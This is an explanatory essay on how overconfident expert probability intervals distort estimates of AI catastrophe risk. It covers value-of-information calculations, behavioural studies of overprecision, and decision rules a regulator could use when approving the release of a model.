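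If we apply the curve with u = 1 to level A on a scale of ratios, the stated interval has a hit rate of about 67%. The mean is about 0.8%, counting any value above 100% as 100%. Uniform stretching to the same hit rate gives a mean of just under 0.6%. Both methods give about a 14% or 15% chance of exceeding 1%. Even a well-measured hit rate therefore doesn't determine the mean, which also depends on how far the worst misses go.

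The hit rate may also depend on the task. Mandelkern and his co-author point out that people who rate their confidence in each of their answers are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Researchers who ask for intervals almost never find them too wide. This is another reason to match seed questions to the real ones in difficulty as well as format.

### The value of another test

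A test is worth paying for if its result might change the decision. Hammitt and Shlyakhter define the test's expected value as the average payoff from deciding after the result, minus the payoff from deciding now. An expert's current beliefs determine how likely the expert thinks each result is. An expert who sees a 4% chance that the risk is above 1% must also see a 4% chance that a perfect test will show that it is.

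Suppose the harm would cost $10 billion and releasing the model brings $100 million a year in benefits, so the two balance at an annual risk of 1%. If the level A interval is taken at face value, perfect knowledge of the risk is worth about $1.2 million a year. It is worth about $12 million if the hit rate is 70%, and about $56 million if the hit rate is 50%. A developer who trusted the stated interval would therefore refuse to pay $10 million for a decisive test that might be worth five times as much. Real tests are worth less than these figures because they resolve only part of the uncertainty.

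Hammitt and Shlyakhter also examined nearly 400 projections of energy demand in 1990. If the loss from a bad forecast grows with the square of the error, the value of perfect information is proportional to the variance of the forecaster's beliefs. Their curve with u at three has about 15 times the variance that the forecasters' stated ranges implied, so anyone who relied on those ranges would have undervalued perfect information by the same factor. The forecasters hadn't said how much probability their ranges held, so the calculation assumes 68%. A lower figure would make them look less overconfident.

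Overprecision can also make information look too valuable. In one of Hammitt and Shlyakhter's examples, one option yields 1 minus the square of an unknown quantity, and the alternative yields nothing. If the quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 3, perfect information is worth 0.22. Someone who wrongly narrows the range to −2 to 2 will value it at 0.33, because they overestimate the chance that the quantity is close enough to zero for the risky option to be worth taking. But when losses are proportional to the uncertain quantity, as in many risk problems, greater uncertainty around the same mean makes information more valuable.

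Narrow intervals also make safety margins look less valuable than they are. Suppose a developer could add safeguards that cut the median risk at level A from 0.3% to 0.1%. If the developer takes the intervals at face value, the chance that the risk exceeds 1% falls from about 4% to almost zero, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. If the hit rate is actually 50%, the chance falls from 23% to 8%, a drop of 15 points. The developer then sees less than a quarter of the benefit and may decide that the safeguards aren't worth adding.

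### How overprecise people act

These calculations assume that people act on their intervals. Albert Mannes and Don Moore tested this in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (2013) without asking for intervals. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, participants in three studies estimated the local high temperature on randomly chosen days and won lottery tickets for accuracy. In some trials they also won tickets if they guessed too high, and in others if they guessed too low. People who know how wrong they might be should shift their guesses far in the safer direction.

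The participants, who guessed temperatures to earn lottery tickets, shifted their guesses in the right direction, but not far enough to account for their errors. The more confident they were, the less they shifted. Only feedback that made their errors look 2.5 times as large as they were counteracted the bias. A regulator who adds a safety margin faces a similar task, though with more time and advice.

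Narrow intervals can make a margin too small. Suppose that guessing a degree too low is nine times as bad as guessing a degree too high. The best guess is then the 90% quantile. If someone's errors have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, they should add a margin of about 13 degrees to their median. If they believe the standard deviation is 5, they will add only about 6 degrees and guess too low 26% of the time instead of 10%.

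The evidence from real businesses is weaker. Ben-David and colleagues compared finance executives' stock market forecasts with their companies' behaviour. Companies whose executive was one standard deviation more overprecise about long-term returns typically invested an extra 0.6% of their assets a year, where the average was 8.7%. Overprecision about the coming year was associated with slightly more debt (1.3 percentage points, on an average of 22.5%) but had no significant relationship with investment.

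Companies that borrow and invest heavily may hire overconfident executives. To examine this, Ben-David and colleagues compared investment in the two years before and after a new finance chief arrived. Investment rose 0.7 points more for each standard deviation of long-term overprecision, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. They call the evidence modest and can't rule out reverse causation.

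Their result on executives' own projects matters more for elicitation. In a 2007 survey of 331 executives, those who were more overprecise about the stock market also gave narrower ranges for the returns on their own companies' investments. The correlation was moderate, with each standard deviation of overprecision about the market associated with ranges about 0.4 standard deviations narrower. This offers some support for using seed questions on a neighbouring subject, though the survey could compare only the widths of the ranges, not whether they contained the actual returns.

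Medicine provides some evidence on whether overconfident people seek too little information. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, cite research in which highly confident doctors made more errors and spent less time considering rarer conditions. They also describe a classic study in which clinicians learned about one patient in stages, becoming much more confident but only slightly more accurate with each stage. Giving a panel a longer dossier might therefore narrow its intervals more than it improves its estimates.

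*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports that medical residents wanted to consult another source in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not significant. Their wish for more information was a poor guide to when they needed it. These studies concern confidence in a diagnosis, not the width of an interval, so they support the general pattern but not the size of the effect in the level A example.

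### What audiences want from advisers

Experts might give narrow intervals because they expect their audience to prefer them. Rude (2023) lists several studies in which overly precise predictions made advisers seem more credible, and a larger number in which advisers who gave ranges seemed at least as credible in some settings.

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons argue that people do not dislike uncertainty as such. They ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. However, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants did dislike it when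 a confident adviser added "probably". When they chose directly between advisers, most preferred the one who expressed uncertainty.

In later work, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people would follow an adviser's forecast instead of their own. In all but one of the studies, adding a confidence interval made people more likely to follow the advice, although the increase was not always statistically significant. These results give experts little reason to leave out an interval. But most of this evidence compares advice that includes a range with advice that doesn't, whereas a panel has to choose between a narrow range and a wide one. A minister might welcome a range of 0.1% to 0.9% but lose patience with one of 0.02% to 4.4%.

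### Intervals too wide to use

The minister would have a point, because correcting all four levels of the example for a hit rate of 50% makes them much harder to tell apart. For levels A to D, the chance that the risk exceeds 1% changes from 4%, 15%, 44% and 73% to 23%, 34%, 47% and 60%.

A very wide interval can support almost any decision. Suppose an expert gives a median of 0.1% and a 90% interval from 0.001% to 10%. A lognormal curve through these points has a mean of about 2.5%, again counting values above 100% as 100%. A campaigner can correctly say that the expected risk is more than twice the limit, and the developer can correctly say that the median is a tenth of it. An expert who fears blame has a reason to give such an interval, since events will rarely prove it wrong.

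With a mean-based rule, the experts' ignorance also counts against a model. If two panels have the same median, the one that knows less will have the higher mean. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but prefers to show the full distribution. This problem is a reason to check whether a high mean comes from evidence of danger or from a tail that an analyst chose, but not a reason to switch to the median.

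### The false-precision objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI at all. When a policy restricts people's freedom, they argue, the government has to be able to explain the numbers behind it to people who disagree. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reposted it in October 2026 because they think newer estimates are no more rigorous.

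A probability can be based on past frequencies, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers use physical theory to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no such theory covers AI. Estimates of extinction from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them answered 1% or less.

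Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it exactly, while the second never answers less than 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts. That figure assumes a logarithmic score, the more sensitive of the two scores Narayanan and Kapoor consider.

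That figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecast the same events, and their true probabilities were spread evenly below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough. This doesn't help with extinction, which nobody can observe repeatedly. But organisers might be able to test forecasters on the annual rates of many kinds of cyberattack, if they could find enough separate cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field or take up forecasting, and under a logarithmic score, the penalty for answering zero is unlimited if the event occurs. They acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk for other reasons, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. This is a political principle, and a regulator deciding whether to approve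 a dangerous product might reasonably place the burden on the developer.

Their objection is weaker against estimates built from measurable stages, such as those in SaferAI's cyber models. Records of ransomware attacks exist, and researchers can run trials of how much AI helps beginners. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and favour measuring how people perform real tasks with AI. But the objection still applies to any stage without data. Suppose an estimate multiplies four stages, and independent evidence puts three of them within a factor of 1.5 either way. If the fourth is a guess about attackers' motives that could be wrong by a factor of 10, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 11, though the three measured stages make it look better founded than it is.

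A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, as they claim. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why such policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. This criticism seems fair. Releasing a model is a decision too, and a developer who calls the risk "negligible" has made an estimate without giving anyone a number to check.

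Another commenter raised a problem that better calibration wouldn't solve. An estimate should describe what happens without the proposed policy, but developers make their systems more controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions, so the meaning of "no mitigation" is unclear. Estimates for a capability threshold largely avoid this problem, as long as the question describes the model, its safeguards and the attackers' access to it.

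Harford adds that experts can estimate a number accurately and still miss the question that matters. He retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. A panel could likewise estimate the risk from phishing correctly while attackers switched to other methods.

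### Decision rules that allow for poor calibration

Reporting only orders of magnitude to avoid false precision makes it impossible to distinguish level A from level C, whose medians both lie between 0.1% and 1%. It is also less cautious than it looks, because after correction for a 50% hit rate, level A has only about a 52% chance of belonging in that band. Publishing a probability for each band would help. For the corrected level A, the probabilities would be 25% below 0.1%, 52% from 0.1% to 1%, and 23% above 1%.

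Another approach is to keep a set of probability distributions instead of choosing one. The regulator could admit that it doesn't know whether the panel's hit rate is nearer 90% or 50%, and calculate the mean both ways:

| Level | Mean at a 90% hit rate | Mean at a 50% hit rate | Compared with the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38% | 1.1% | Depends on the hit rate |
| B | 0.63% | 1.9% | Depends on the hit rate |
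| C | 1.1% | 3.4% | Above it either way |
| D | 1.9% | 5.7% | Above it either way |

This shows which decisions depend on the panel's calibration, but the regulator still needs a rule for making them. A regulator who requires every mean in the set to be below the limit stops at A, while one who acts only if every mean is above it stops at C. The value of further testing also depends on the rule, which is how *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) treats it. The set also has to exclude hit rates close to zero, because otherwise no model will pass the stricter rule.

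A fixed margin is simpler. The regulator compares the median with a stricter limit, chosen so that the mean stays below 1%. The median has to be below 0.8% if the intervals are calibrated, and below about 0.27% if their hit rate is 50%, in which case level A just fails. A developer can't get round this rule by asking its experts for narrower intervals, because the rule doesn't use them. But the margin is the same for a well-studied risk and a pure guess, and a regulator who applies it to intervals that have already been widened will correct for the same error twice. As panels build up a record, regulators could adjust the margin, in line with the EU's code.

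For levels A and B, where the answer depends on the hit rate, a trigger for more testing seems better than any of these rules alone. The developer would have to run an uplift trial at level A and stop the release at level C. This rule fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice fairly well, because it imposes a relatively small burden if the risk is negligible and gives a warning if it isn't. It also depends less on the exact width of anyone's interval.

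The regulator would have to specify the trial in advance, including the result that would block a release, or a developer could keep testing until it got the result it wanted. The regulator would also have to decide what the developer may do before the trial ends. A reversible release, like the one suggested for level B, is possible if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download, it can't take them back, so the trial has to come first.
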